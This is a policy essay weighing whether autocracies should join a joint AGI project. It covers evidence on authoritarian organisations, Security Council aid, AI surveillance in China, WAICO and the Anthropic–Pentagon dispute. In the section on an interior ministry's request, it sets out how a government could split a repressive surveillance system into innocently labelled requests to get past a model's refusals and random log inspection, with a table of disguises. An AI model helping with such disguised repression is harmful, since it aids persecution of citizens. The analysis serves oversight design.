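The fall is only about 3% of the scale, even after five years. The correction for selection can also account only for factors that have been measured, and no dataset records how badly a ruler wants to stay in power. But two other checks gave the results we would expect if the effect is real. Democracies that belonged to authoritarian organisations showed no similar decline, and the least authoritarian organisation a dictatorship belonged to had no harmful effect.

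In a third check, Cottiero and Haggard gave richer fellow members more weight, and the result no longer held. They attribute this to wealth being concentrated among democracies. Debre similarly found no sign that richer organisations protected their members better. Money may not be the main benefit of membership, at least in these organisations.

Cottiero and Haggard also controlled for how many organisations each country shared with China and with Russia. Countries that shared more organisations with Russia tended to become less democratic later, while those that shared more with China tended to become more democratic. Cottiero and Haggard included these figures only to rule out other explanations, so neither result is a reliable estimate of Chinese or Russian influence. Still, the results don't support the idea that belonging to the same organisations as China makes a government more repressive.

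Of the 29 most authoritarian organisations in the study, 24 have commitments to police cooperation, which can include sending dissidents home. Twenty have sent election observers to a member state, 19 provide loans or grants, and 12 have intervened militarily in a member state. An AGI project would have little reason to arrest exiles or send troops, so some of the ways these organisations help their members wouldn't apply to it.

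### Prestige

Autocrats clearly want international approval. Cottiero and Haggard describe regional organisations that send observers to endorse rigged elections, and *Understanding Authoritarian Regionalism* argues that autocrats make their regional organisations look respectable by adopting economic integration programmes based largely on the European Union's. But this only shows that rulers think prestige is useful. Showing that membership impressed a country's citizens would require surveys from before and after it joined.

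The UN Convention Against Torture comes closer to a test, because signing it brings no obvious reward. The Monkey Cage (2010), a political science blog, reports that scholars have found no evidence that authoritarian states are rewarded for signing human rights treaties. Many sign anyway, including some of the worst offenders. In *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), the political scientist James Vreeland compares the rates at which dictatorships ratified the convention between 1985 and 1996. On one measure of torture, no dictatorship that refrained from torture ratified, while those that tortured occasionally ratified at a rate of 3.4% a year and those that tortured frequently at 5.8%.

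Vreeland explains this as a selection effect. Where a dictator allows several political parties, more people dare to criticise him, some go further than he will tolerate, and the police torture more people. The parties also press him for concessions, and ratifying a weakly enforced treaty is an easy one to make. Augusto Pinochet legalised several parties in Chile in 1987, signed the convention that year and ratified it in 1988.

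*Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2011) argues that such regimes sign to discourage their opponents. The convention makes it easier for foreign courts to prosecute officials who lose power, so a ruler who signs it and keeps torturing shows his opponents that he expects never to lose power, and some of them give up. Among 129 authoritarian regimes, those that went on to sign scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on torture than those that never did. They also lasted longer than similar regimes that didn't sign.

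Hollyer and Rosendorff point out that the link between torture and signing loses statistical significance in Vreeland's analysis only when he adds many other variables, and that the estimate doesn't shrink much. But they accept that selection explains part of the longer survival, since the rulers who sign are also those who will fight hardest to stay in power. Their results also suggest that torture falls after a government signs. That fall alone would look like evidence that the treaty had worked, but it may happen because the government has less opposition left to suppress.

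In Vreeland's explanation, the ruler placates a few parties, and in Hollyer and Rosendorff's, he benefits because his opponents know he is ignoring the treaty. Neither shows that international prestige wins over the public, so the evidence that prestige strengthens autocrats is fairly weak. The studies also give founders a reason not to treat a government's willingness to sign a human rights promise as evidence that it means to keep it.

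### Money

The best evidence on the effects of money comes from the UN Security Council, whose temporary members receive extra American aid. Selection bias is less of a problem there because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that population is the only robust predictor of which countries win a seat, while poverty and existing aid make little difference.

The study covers four years from each country's election to the UN Security Council, including the two-year term and the two years afterwards. Income per person grew by 5.2% in these countries, compared with 8.7% elsewhere. The journal version, *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (2010), calls the difference a 3.5% contraction relative to other countries, but the members' economies still grew on average.

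Bueno de Mesquita and Smith then matched each member with four non-members of similar population, income and level of democracy. The harm appeared only in countries that weren't democracies:

| Estimated effect after four years | Democracies | Non-democracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in income per person | 0.7 points higher (not significant) | 5.0 points lower |
| Democracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.02 higher (not significant) | 0.06 lower |
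| Press restrictions, from 0 to 100 | 0.2 lower (not significant) | 5.8 higher |

Their explanation is that most autocrats face a dilemma. People who can communicate and organise freely produce more, which gives the ruler more to tax, but they can also organise against him. With money from abroad, he can restrict the press and public meetings and still pay his supporters, even if the economy produces less.

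The result for democracy is less certain than the one for growth. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared countries only with others in the same region and year, the estimated fall in an autocracy's democracy score was about 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. Countries whose democracy had recently declined were also more likely to win a seat. This pattern came mainly from African countries, which largely take turns on the Council, so it may be a coincidence.

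Researchers also disagree about whether aid causes the damage. Bashir and Lim (2013), in *Misplaced Blame*, looked only at members whose aid didn't rise and found the same poor outcomes, again worst in non-democracies. They suggest that a seat may make governments less afraid of international sanctions, or that the choice of members is biased in some unnoticed way.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith replied that aid is only one kind of easy money. Nigeria's aid fell after it joined the Council, but its foreign debt rose from 4% of national income in 1976 to 20% in 1981, which gave its rulers plenty to spend. This is a reasonable defence, and they also found that members' debts generally rose, except where aid had increased a lot. But if loans, aid and trade deals all count, the theory is hard to test because few members, if any, received nothing.

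In the clearest single case, Bahrain's ruler received both money and soldiers. During the protests of 2011, the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six monarchies, promised at least $10 billion each to Bahrain and Oman for housing and infrastructure, and Saudi-led troops entered Bahrain in the council's name. Cottiero and Haggard note that Bahrain's democracy score fell markedly afterwards. The monarchy survived, but nobody can tell how much the money contributed.

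### Protection from criticism

The UN General Assembly elects 47 governments to the Human Rights Council, which examines abuses around the world, and repressive governments are often among them. *Consultation, Co-Optation, and Crackdown* notes a growing body of research finding that authoritarian states use international organisations to make themselves more secure at home, even though joining such a body might look like a step towards reform. As members, they can direct attention towards some abuses and away from others.

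A seat on an international human rights body could give a government prestige and protection, since it can tell its citizens that the world trusts it on human rights while voting against inquiries into its own conduct. Repressive governments that expect criticism have the most reason to want a seat, so their presence doesn't prove that the seat protects them, and critics might watch them more closely after they win it. A good test would compare how much criticism a government received before, during and after its term with how much a similar government without a seat received.

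Zimbabwe provides stronger evidence that membership protects repressive governments. After the Southern African Development Community's new court ruled against Mugabe's government on human rights grounds, the member states soon got rid of the court. They could do this because enough of them preferred having no court to having one that might rule against them next.

Cottiero, Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Illiberal Regimes and International Organizations* that an authoritarian government's influence in an organization depends on who the other members are and how they make decisions. In an AGI project, a lone autocracy with a small share of the votes would need the democracies' help to stop criticism.

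Democracies that wanted an autocracy to keep accepting inspections, or to vote with them, would have a reason to say less about its prisons, even if it never asked them to. Such restraint would fit Bashir and Lim's suggestion that members of the Security Council worry less about sanctions. It would also be hard to observe, because researchers would have to identify criticism that governments would otherwise have made.

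### Organisations run by democracies

Jon Pevehouse found that regional organisations made up mostly of democracies help their members become and remain democratic. A new government that wants reform can use membership to make its promises more believable, because the organisation can punish a successor who breaks them. The other members can also give reformers money and advice. Cottiero and Haggard accept that this earlier research showed real benefits for democracy and human rights, and they designed their own study partly to see what happens when the members are autocracies.

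A country already on its way to democracy is more likely to apply to a democratic organisation, and the organisation is more likely to admit it, so some members would have reformed without joining. Membership can also lock in reforms only if a government wants to bind itself or its successors, and a settled dictatorship doesn't. Russia has long belonged to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe alongside dozens of democracies, and its government is still authoritarian.

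Anna Meyerrose, by contrast, found that organisations that promote democracy can also contribute to backsliding in new democracies. This could happen because international bodies deal mostly with presidents and ministers, who then gain power over parliaments and courts. Her finding is compatible with Pevehouse's, since an organisation could help a country hold free elections and still strengthen whoever wins them.

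The secrecy of an AGI project might make that problem worse. The danger would apply to elected governments, including that of the United States, as well as autocratic ones. Founders who worry about what membership does inside a country should therefore consider its effects in every member country.

### How an AGI project would differ

Taken literally, Cottiero and Haggard's results imply that membership would be slightly beneficial. Suppose an autocracy belongs to three organisations whose other members average 3 on the ten-point democracy scale, and it joins an AGI project whose other members average 8. Its average across the four rises from 3 to 4.25. On their estimates, its own democracy score after five years would be about 0.2 points higher than if it had not joined.

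This is a poor forecast, though it shows that evidence about dictators' clubs is not grounds for condemning a project in which democracies hold most of the votes. The Security Council is probably a better guide. Three of its five permanent members are democracies, and the harm seems to have come from the benefits that autocracies received while they had a vote other states wanted. A project led by democracies could do similar harm if those democracies needed an autocracy's vote or its restraint.

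The payments could also be much larger than the roughly $16 million a year that Kuziemko and Werker found for a typical developing country on the Council. Under MacAskill's draft, an autocracy of 50 million people would receive about $560 million for good standing alone if profits were $1 trillion. If it joined and held 2% of the equity, it would receive about $20 billion, though it would have paid for the shares. Nobody has studied the effect of payments this large, and multiplying the Security Council results by 35 would not give a meaningful estimate. But there is little reason to think that larger payments would help a ruler less than small ones.

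How the ruler divides the money would also matter. If he split $560 million equally among all citizens, each share would be too small to change anyone's politics, but if he split it among 300 essential supporters, each would get almost $1.9 million.

An autocrat now has to leave people some freedom, even though it could threaten his control, because he needs their work. AGI could remove this dilemma. If AI did most of the work, he could collect revenue from whoever owned the machines and would lose little by restricting everyone else. Access to the models might therefore help him more than the project's profits would, even if he never used them for surveillance or censorship.

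Denying an autocracy a vote wouldn't keep the project from strengthening its ruler, because MacAskill's scheme also pays countries outside the project. The ruler would lose some prestige and perhaps some protection, but would still receive money and buy access to models. Giving a government benefits instead of control might make the founders safer from it but do nothing for its citizens. The founders could try to pay the citizens directly, but the ruler could tax the payments or spend less on public services.

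The danger also varies between autocracies. China's payment for good standing would be about $9 billion on the same profits, which is tiny for an economy of its size, so the technology would matter far more to Beijing than the money. The rulers of a small, poor country might find $560 million a year very useful, and might have few uses for the models that ready-made products couldn't meet. Some people inside these governments may also want reform. Debre, writing for Democracy Without Borders, suggests that even dictators' clubs may offer such people opportunities, and a project full of democracies might offer them more. But a ruler who chose the delegation and controlled the money could block them.

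## Whether members can be barred from using the project's AI for repression

A government could use the project's models to find, watch and punish its critics, whether it had access as a member or as an outside customer. The founders could forbid this, but they would still have to detect it, which would be difficult because much of this use would look like ordinary administration.

### What AI adds to repression

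The best evidence on whether AI helps an autocracy control its people is about facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about three million government contracts. In about 28,000 of those contracts, police and other public security bodies bought from facial-recognition firms. One city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

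Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest, so places with many protests will also have a lot of the technology, even if it reduces protest. This makes its effect hard to measure. Beraja and colleagues therefore used variation in the weather, which affects how much people protest but which police can't control. If facial recognition reduces unrest, weather that favours protest should lead to less unrest where police have more of the technology.

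The study found that an increase of one standard deviation in the facial recognition police had bought reduced the effect of the weather on protests by a quarter. When the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras without the software made no difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools. The result for hospitals and schools makes it less likely that the pattern arises simply because well-run cities have both better technology and fewer protests.

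The result is somewhat uncertain. The police chose where to buy, and in the simplest analysis the effect is significant only at the 10% level, though it is stronger after adjusting for population. The data cover only unrest that reached the news. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

They also found that in the two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firm became three times as likely to start exporting. An autocracy that bought its surveillance tools at home would therefore build up an industry that could partly replace the project's models if the founders ever cut off the state's access.

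The more recent evidence is about language models and is much thinner. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an apparent surveillance operation, seemingly from China, that used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American laboratory. Later that year, OpenAI banned a user with a likely connection to a government entity who wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". According to The Washington Times (2025), the tool would have compared transport bookings with police records to spot Uyghurs who were travelling. Another banned user wanted project plans for a tool to scan social media for political and religious content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports online activity that matched tactics a user had described, aimed at dissidents and critics around the world and people in China.

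The two users OpenAI banned in late 2025 wanted documents, and neither asked the model to do the surveillance itself. Their cases show that people planning surveillance systems find a chatbot useful for the paperwork. The cases don't show that the systems worked, or how many users OpenAI failed to catch.

### Whom a treaty clause would bind

MacAskill's draft treaty has a clause against persecution, but its wording is ambiguous. The benefits that Forethought lists for countries in good standing include commitments not to use AI "to persecute people on its own soil". If "its" refers to the country making the commitment, a member promises not to persecute people at home. If it refers to the country receiving the commitment, a member promises not to persecute people in that other country, which would protect a dictator's subjects from foreign governments but not from the dictator.

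Either way, only the members make the promise. Since members get all the benefits that outsiders in good standing get, they presumably owe the promise to one another too. But the list of members' duties covers money, training runs and a general obligation to follow the project's other agreements, with nothing about repression.

Enforcing the agreements counts as a major decision, so the United States could block any action against itself or a friendly government. A better clause would bind every government with access to the models and name the forbidden acts, such as tracking or detaining people because of their religion, ethnicity or peaceful politics. It would also let an independent panel decide whether a government had broken the rule, so that no member could veto the finding.

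### A request from an interior ministry

Even a clear clause against repression can't be enforced unless somebody notices breaches. Suppose a member's interior ministry asks the project's model for software that merges tax, travel, telephone and police records and ranks every adult by "security risk". If the ministry held the model weights, it could retrain the model to stop refusing such requests, and nobody outside would know. The project can avoid this by keeping the weights on its own machines and selling access through a monitored service, as MacAskill suggests for countries in good standing. His draft would also let the project release a model's weights by a major decision, but a release would permanently end the project's control over how people used that model.

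A monitored service lets the project see each request and close the ministry's account. It is most useful when the model itself has to do the work every day, such as picking suspicious messages out of millions. It is much less useful against the ranking software, because once the model has written the program, the ministry can run it on its own computers for years.

The model specification could require the model to refuse requests for help with repression. This would probably stop a ministry that was as open about its purpose as the user who put "Uyghur-Related" in the name of his project. A more careful official would split the job into pieces and give each one an innocent label.

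| What the ministry wants | What it could ask for | What might give it away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match each person's tax, travel and telephone records | A program to remove duplicate entries from the benefit rolls | A benefits office has no need for telephone records |
| Score people on their religion and their contact with activists | A formula that ranks taxpayers for audit, with the columns renamed | The real data, though the ministry could send a test file of invented people |
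| Alert the police when someone with a high score travels | An alert system for stolen passports | A watch list much longer than the number of stolen passports |
| Decide whom to detain | Nothing, since officials can do this themselves | Nothing in the project's records |

Rules strict enough to stop members from merging records and ranking people would also block legitimate work, because tax offices in democracies do the same to decide whom to audit. The specification could instead forbid only scores based on religion, ethnicity or political opinion, but a ministry can often infer these from where people were born and whom they telephone.

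A more capable model might be harder to fool, since it could request details about who would use the program and detect answers that didn't fit. This is a reason to expect refusals to improve, though a model given only one harmless piece of the program may have nothing suspicious to detect.

Inspectors with access to the usage logs could piece the job together, but they would need tools that link the ministry's requests to each other and to those from companies that might be working for it. Reading requests at random would rarely be enough. If the ministry split the job into 40 requests and inspectors read a random 1% of all requests, they would have a 33% chance of seeing at least one piece and only a 6% chance of seeing two or more. The logs would also contain medical records and details of genuine criminal investigations, so democracies as well as autocracies would be reluctant to open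 them to foreigners.

The last barrier is the threat of losing access. It would worry a government that ran its hospitals and tax system on the project's models, but cutting off the whole country would hurt patients and taxpayers before it hurt the police, so the founders might hesitate. OpenAI's experience suggests that people would also get around a ban. One user it banned may have used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to reach the service from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work. The ministry could write its ranking software with someone else's weaker model, perhaps a little more slowly.

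The barriers would therefore work best against repression that needs the project's strongest models continuously, such as AI monitoring of every citizen's conversations. They would do little to stop a ministry that needed the models only once.

### Interpol, American aid and European exports

Interpol, the international police organisation, has long had a similar problem. Article 3 of its constitution forbids any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character. Governments have still pursued exiles through its red notices, which ask police abroad to find and arrest someone. In 2018 Thailand detained Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, on a notice that Bahrain had requested. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months.

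Bahrain presented the case as an ordinary crime, vandalism of a police station, much as the ministry would present its software as an audit tool. Misuse of Interpol is easier to detect than misuse of an AGI project would be, because a red notice names a person, who can find out about it and complain. Someone with a high security score might never learn that the score existed or that the project's model had helped produce it.

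The Leahy law bars US aid to a particular unit of a foreign security force, rather than to the whole country, if there is credible information that the unit has committed gross violations of human rights. The project could similarly close the account of a member's interior ministry and let hospitals keep their access. But the ministry could ask the transport department to make its requests, and software is even easier to pass between departments than weapons are.

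Under the European Union's export rules, authorities can require a licence for surveillance technology that isn't on the control list if it may be intended for internal repression. But the rules define such technology as items specially designed for covert surveillance, which excludes a general-purpose model. Authorities also have to judge, before delivery, what the buyer will do. The project could instead keep monitoring how a customer used its service and could withdraw it.

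### When the government is a democracy

The most important recent dispute over a developer's limits on surveillance was between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. In early 2026 the department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its technology. Days later he declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that can keep a company's products out of defense contracts.

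Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

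The appeals court's reasoning is relevant to any plan that relies on refusals. The government presented evidence that Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that an operation the Department of War might carry out would breach its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. The court found this fear reasonable and treated Anthropic's lack of harmful intent as irrelevant. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), it also didn't matter whether the company could reach the model after delivery, because training alone could constrain the department.

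The decision may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and thinks Anthropic's chances are better than usual because one judge dissented and the California court disagreed. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

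Whatever the full court decides, the dispute shows that a democratic government may treat limits in a model as a threat to national security. In a joint project, foreign governments would help set those limits. Loosening the constraints on the model specification would be a major decision, so Washington would need the agreement of five other founders before its agencies could use the model as they wished. Washington might find needing that agreement even harder to accept than a company's terms of service.

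The Pentagon's worry about reliability is reasonable, because an army needs to know before an operation what its software will refuse to do. The project could publish a list of refusals in advance and test them with every member. This would prevent surprises, but members would still disagree about what the AI should refuse.

Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, supports the California ruling but argues that privacy shouldn't depend on private talks between the military and an AI company. He wants Congress to pass laws that limit surveillance. This is a good argument in the United States, where courts could enforce such laws against the government, but it helps much less in an autocracy, where the legislature usually passes what the ruler wants. Limits imposed from outside may be the only ones that bind an autocratic government.

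### The sovereignty objection

An autocracy would reply that other countries have no say in how it polices its own territory. China says that countries should have equal rights to AI regardless of their social system, and it would probably see a ban on repression as a way for Western governments to judge its politics. The coalition Amodei proposes has the same tension, because its members would keep full authority over their own affairs but would also have to reject AI-powered repression.

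Conditions on how a country uses the project's AI are much closer to interference in its affairs if it gave up its own AGI programme in return for access. The usual defence of such conditions is that nobody has a right to a service on their own terms, and a government that dislikes the conditions can do without the project's models and police its territory as before. This defence is weaker for a project that forbids everyone else to build AGI than for an ordinary supplier.

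The conditions would be easier to defend if they were narrow and applied to everyone. The founders would have to accept the same forbidden uses, inspectors and penalties as China. They would also have to give up the power to block findings against themselves, which MacAskill's draft leaves with the United States. An autocracy might still refuse. But if the United States insisted that its own agencies be allowed to use the AI for "all lawful purposes", other governments could demand the same, including dictatorships where the ruler decides what is lawful.

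### Police and soldiers who can't refuse

Surveillance can identify a ruler's opponents, but people still have to arrest them. If enough police and soldiers refuse, he may lose power, however much he knows. AI that replaced them could therefore strengthen him more than any improvement in surveillance.

Amodei, writing about democracies, warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to reject. Suppose a crackdown needs 10,000 soldiers, each with a 5% chance of refusing to fire. About 500 would refuse, and the rest would see them do it. If five operators, each with the same 5% chance of refusing, could run a machine force instead, the chance that none of them refused would be 77%. These numbers are invented, and a ruler would choose five operators more carefully than 10,000 soldiers.

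There is a small sign of this change in China. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is far from a robot police force, and nobody has yet seen how full automation would affect a regime. Human soldiers have also carried out most of history's massacres, so their willingness to refuse orders is an unreliable protection. A ruler with an automated army would also face a new risk, since whoever controlled its command system could turn it against him.

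The barriers against surveillance software would work poorly against such an army. Drones have to keep working when their connection fails, so the model would probably run on the drones themselves rather than through a monitored service. The founders would have to decide whether to supply model weights for weapons at all. If they supplied them, a ban on domestic use would be hard to enforce, because drones bought to defend a border could also patrol the capital.

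Amodei would ban the use of autonomous weapons at home but not against foreign enemies. He also suggests that judges or a legal review panel could hold an off switch for them. In an autocracy the judges would answer to the ruler, so the switch would protect people only if someone outside the country held it. No government that took its defence seriously would let foreigners switch off its army, so withholding the weapons is the safer choice for the founders.

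## Whether exclusion creates a rival bloc

Chinese companies are already close to the frontier, so a joint AGI project will have a rival of some kind whatever its founders decide. People who want to include China often warn that it would otherwise build a rival, and the strength of that argument depends on how much exclusion would raise the chance of a dangerous one. A rival would be dangerous if it were close enough behind that both sides cut corners on safety, or hostile enough to attack the project.

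### How much exclusion would have to change

Suppose that admitting a state would do harm *E* by strengthening its government, and that a race against a dangerous rival would do harm *H*. The chance of such a rival is *p*<sub>out</sub> if the founders exclude the state and *p*<sub>in</sub> if they admit it. Founders who want to do the least harm should exclude the state if

*E* > (*p*<sub>out</sub> − *p*<sub>in</sub>) × *H*

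As an invented example, suppose a race would do 100 units of harm, and the chance of a dangerous rival is 90% if China is excluded and 50% if it is admitted. Exclusion then raises the chance by 40 percentage points, which adds 40 units of expected harm, so the founders should exclude China only if admitting it would do more than 40 units of harm in other ways. Founders who looked only at the 90% would admit China even if its membership did 80 units of harm, because they would overlook the 50% chance of a rival with China in the project.

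The answer depends heavily on how far membership would change the state's plans. These numbers are also invented:

| State | Chance of a dangerous rival if excluded | Chance if admitted | Exclude if admission does more harm than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, if membership would change its plans | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| China, if it would run a full national programme anyway | 90% | 85% | 5 |
| An autocracy with no leading AI company | 3% | 2% | 1 |

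The formula treats every race as equally harmful, which is probably wrong. A member that ran a covert parallel programme could use what its engineers had learned inside the project. If that made the race 40% worse, the threshold in the first row would fall from 40 to 20. But an excluded state might be more hostile. If that made the race after exclusion 20% worse, the threshold would instead rise from 40 to 58.

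States can also be admitted on different terms, such as a share of the profits with or without a vote. If a share of the profits alone reduced the chance of a dangerous rival from 90% to 60%, and adding a vote reduced it to 50%, the founders should weigh the harm of the vote against those last ten points, not the full 40.

### The organisation in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the closest thing to a rival bloc so far. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more signed at the end of the month, and the total soon reached 38.

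Most of the organisation's members are autocracies. On V-Dem's measure, about seven of the 29 founders are democracies, including Brazil, South Africa, Senegal and two uncertain cases, Kenya and Malaysia. The other founders include China, Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Myanmar. Of the eight countries that signed in late July, only Dominica is a democracy, and the rest include Iran, Vietnam and Sudan. No G7 or EU member had joined when The Business Times' *Waico* discussed the organisation this autumn.

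WAICO's rules let any state apply. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the agreement sets no criteria for membership. It limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's tasks include training officials, aligning technical standards, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and encouraging open-source software, but not building AGI.

A Council of all the members decides by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, that means 26 votes if everyone attends and votes, and as few as 18 if only 26 do. Autocracies have enough votes to pass anything without the democracies, but China has only one vote and no veto, a much weaker formal position than the 52% that MacAskill's draft would give the United States. China will probably have more influence than its single vote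 suggests, because it proposed the organisation and hosts it.

The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China was the first, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, which would leave one more ratification needed.

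It is hard to tell whether exclusion caused any of this. Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the organisation in July 2025, nearly three years after the United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Xi used the launch to criticise such restrictions. But China also had reasons to create WAICO that did not depend on the restrictions. Veronika Blablová's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (CEIAS, 2026) describes it as mostly bringing together things China already does with individual countries. She expects it to help China find partners, win support for its positions at the UN and open markets for its AI. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 thinks it will make state control of information look normal, which China might want even without the restrictions.

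WAICO could provide a legal framework for a later AGI project, because its treaty allows cooperation on AI research, lets the Council create new bodies, and lets the organisation earn money from joint projects. Most members could add little to the research, however. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* notes that the members cover nearly half the world's population, but that most have limited technical ability. They could still supply minerals, electricity and sites for data centres, and Chinese companies already rent computing power abroad.

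### Making countries choose

Pax Silica, the American counterpart to WAICO, is a non-binding initiative to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. The United States launched it in December 2025 with six partners, including Japan, Israel and Singapore. Its declaration has 25 signatories, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. China had proposed WAICO five months before the launch, so the proposal can't have been a response to Pax Silica.

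Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, as TechCentral notes, and is a possible source of critical minerals for the United States. At WAICO's launch in Shanghai, Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership and said the organization could become a leading institution for AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The State Department has drafted a letter to end this overlap but had not sent it by early September. The letter is addressed to the 35 countries that signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June, and it warns them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It never names China, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*.

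Unlike refusing China a seat, this kind of exclusion would leave China's own programme to go on as before but might force countries that now deal with both sides to commit to one. China would lose minerals and data centres in countries that chose Washington, but those that sided with Beijing would make a loose organisation into something more like a bloc. A founder who wants fewer dangerous rivals should care mainly about the few countries whose chips, energy or scientists would make a real difference to China.

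Exclusion can also push friendly countries towards independence. When the Trump administration stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, published by Brookings, argued that the embargo treated allies as adversaries and encouraged them to respond in kind. The embargo also added to an existing desire for AI that Washington couldn't switch off. It probably wouldn't lead Germany or Japan to join a Chinese bloc, but either might spend more on its own models and less on a joint project.

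### How far behind China is

An excluded China is more dangerous to the project if it is close behind. Estimates of the gap vary widely:

| Who | When | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 2025 | The nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | American models are at least several months ahead |
| President Trump | September 2026 | The United States leads by at least a year, maybe 18 months, and some people say two years |
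| Scott Bessent, US Treasury secretary | November 2026 | China's chips are "probably many years behind" |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports Trump's figure, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's. Neither man cited a measurement, and both were defending their own policy. Anthropic also has an interest, since it wants tighter chip controls, but its estimate is the most modest of the American ones. In CEIAS's collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero judges that recent Chinese systems such as Kimi K3 approach frontier quality at a fraction of Western prices. A gap of between six months and a year and a half seems reasonable for models, with a wider one for chips.

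These estimates can all be roughly right, because a company can copy methods much faster than a country can build chip factories. If the last steps to AGI required far more computing power than today's models do, the lag in chips would matter more as AGI approached.

China is also ahead on some measures. The Next Web reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama in 2026. Downloads of free models are weak evidence of who will reach AGI first, but they do mean that much of the world already relies on Chinese AI. García Herrero sees a weakness in this approach, because companies that give their models away can't charge much for them and may lack the money to keep competing unless the state pays.

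Bessent's remarks about chips are some of the best evidence on how an excluded country responds when it is partly readmitted. The United States now lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders because they were trying to build their own supply. China wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to avoid depending on a supplier that might cut them off again.

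If AGI followed the same pattern, an offer of membership would do less to prevent a rival the later it came. An invitation that might have cut the chance of a dangerous rival to 50% in 2026 might cut it only to 80% in 2030, because by then China would have paid for its own programme and would have less reason to trust the founders.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and the two governments described the results differently. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* covers the May meeting. The American account of the September meeting comes from a White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). For the November meeting in Shenzhen, the Chinese account is in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US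 relations* (2026), and the American account comes from Bessent's television interview and a Trump press conference described in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | Trump said they had discussed "guardrails"; the White House confirmed no new dialogue | The leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI |
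| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for AI incidents | A way to communicate about AI incidents, and a dialogue in November |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in any military decision AI makes; "joint guardrails" | More coordination on safety risks, so that AI always stays under human control |

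The incident channel could be useful if an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, because a quick message might stop the attacked country's government from treating the attack as deliberate. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

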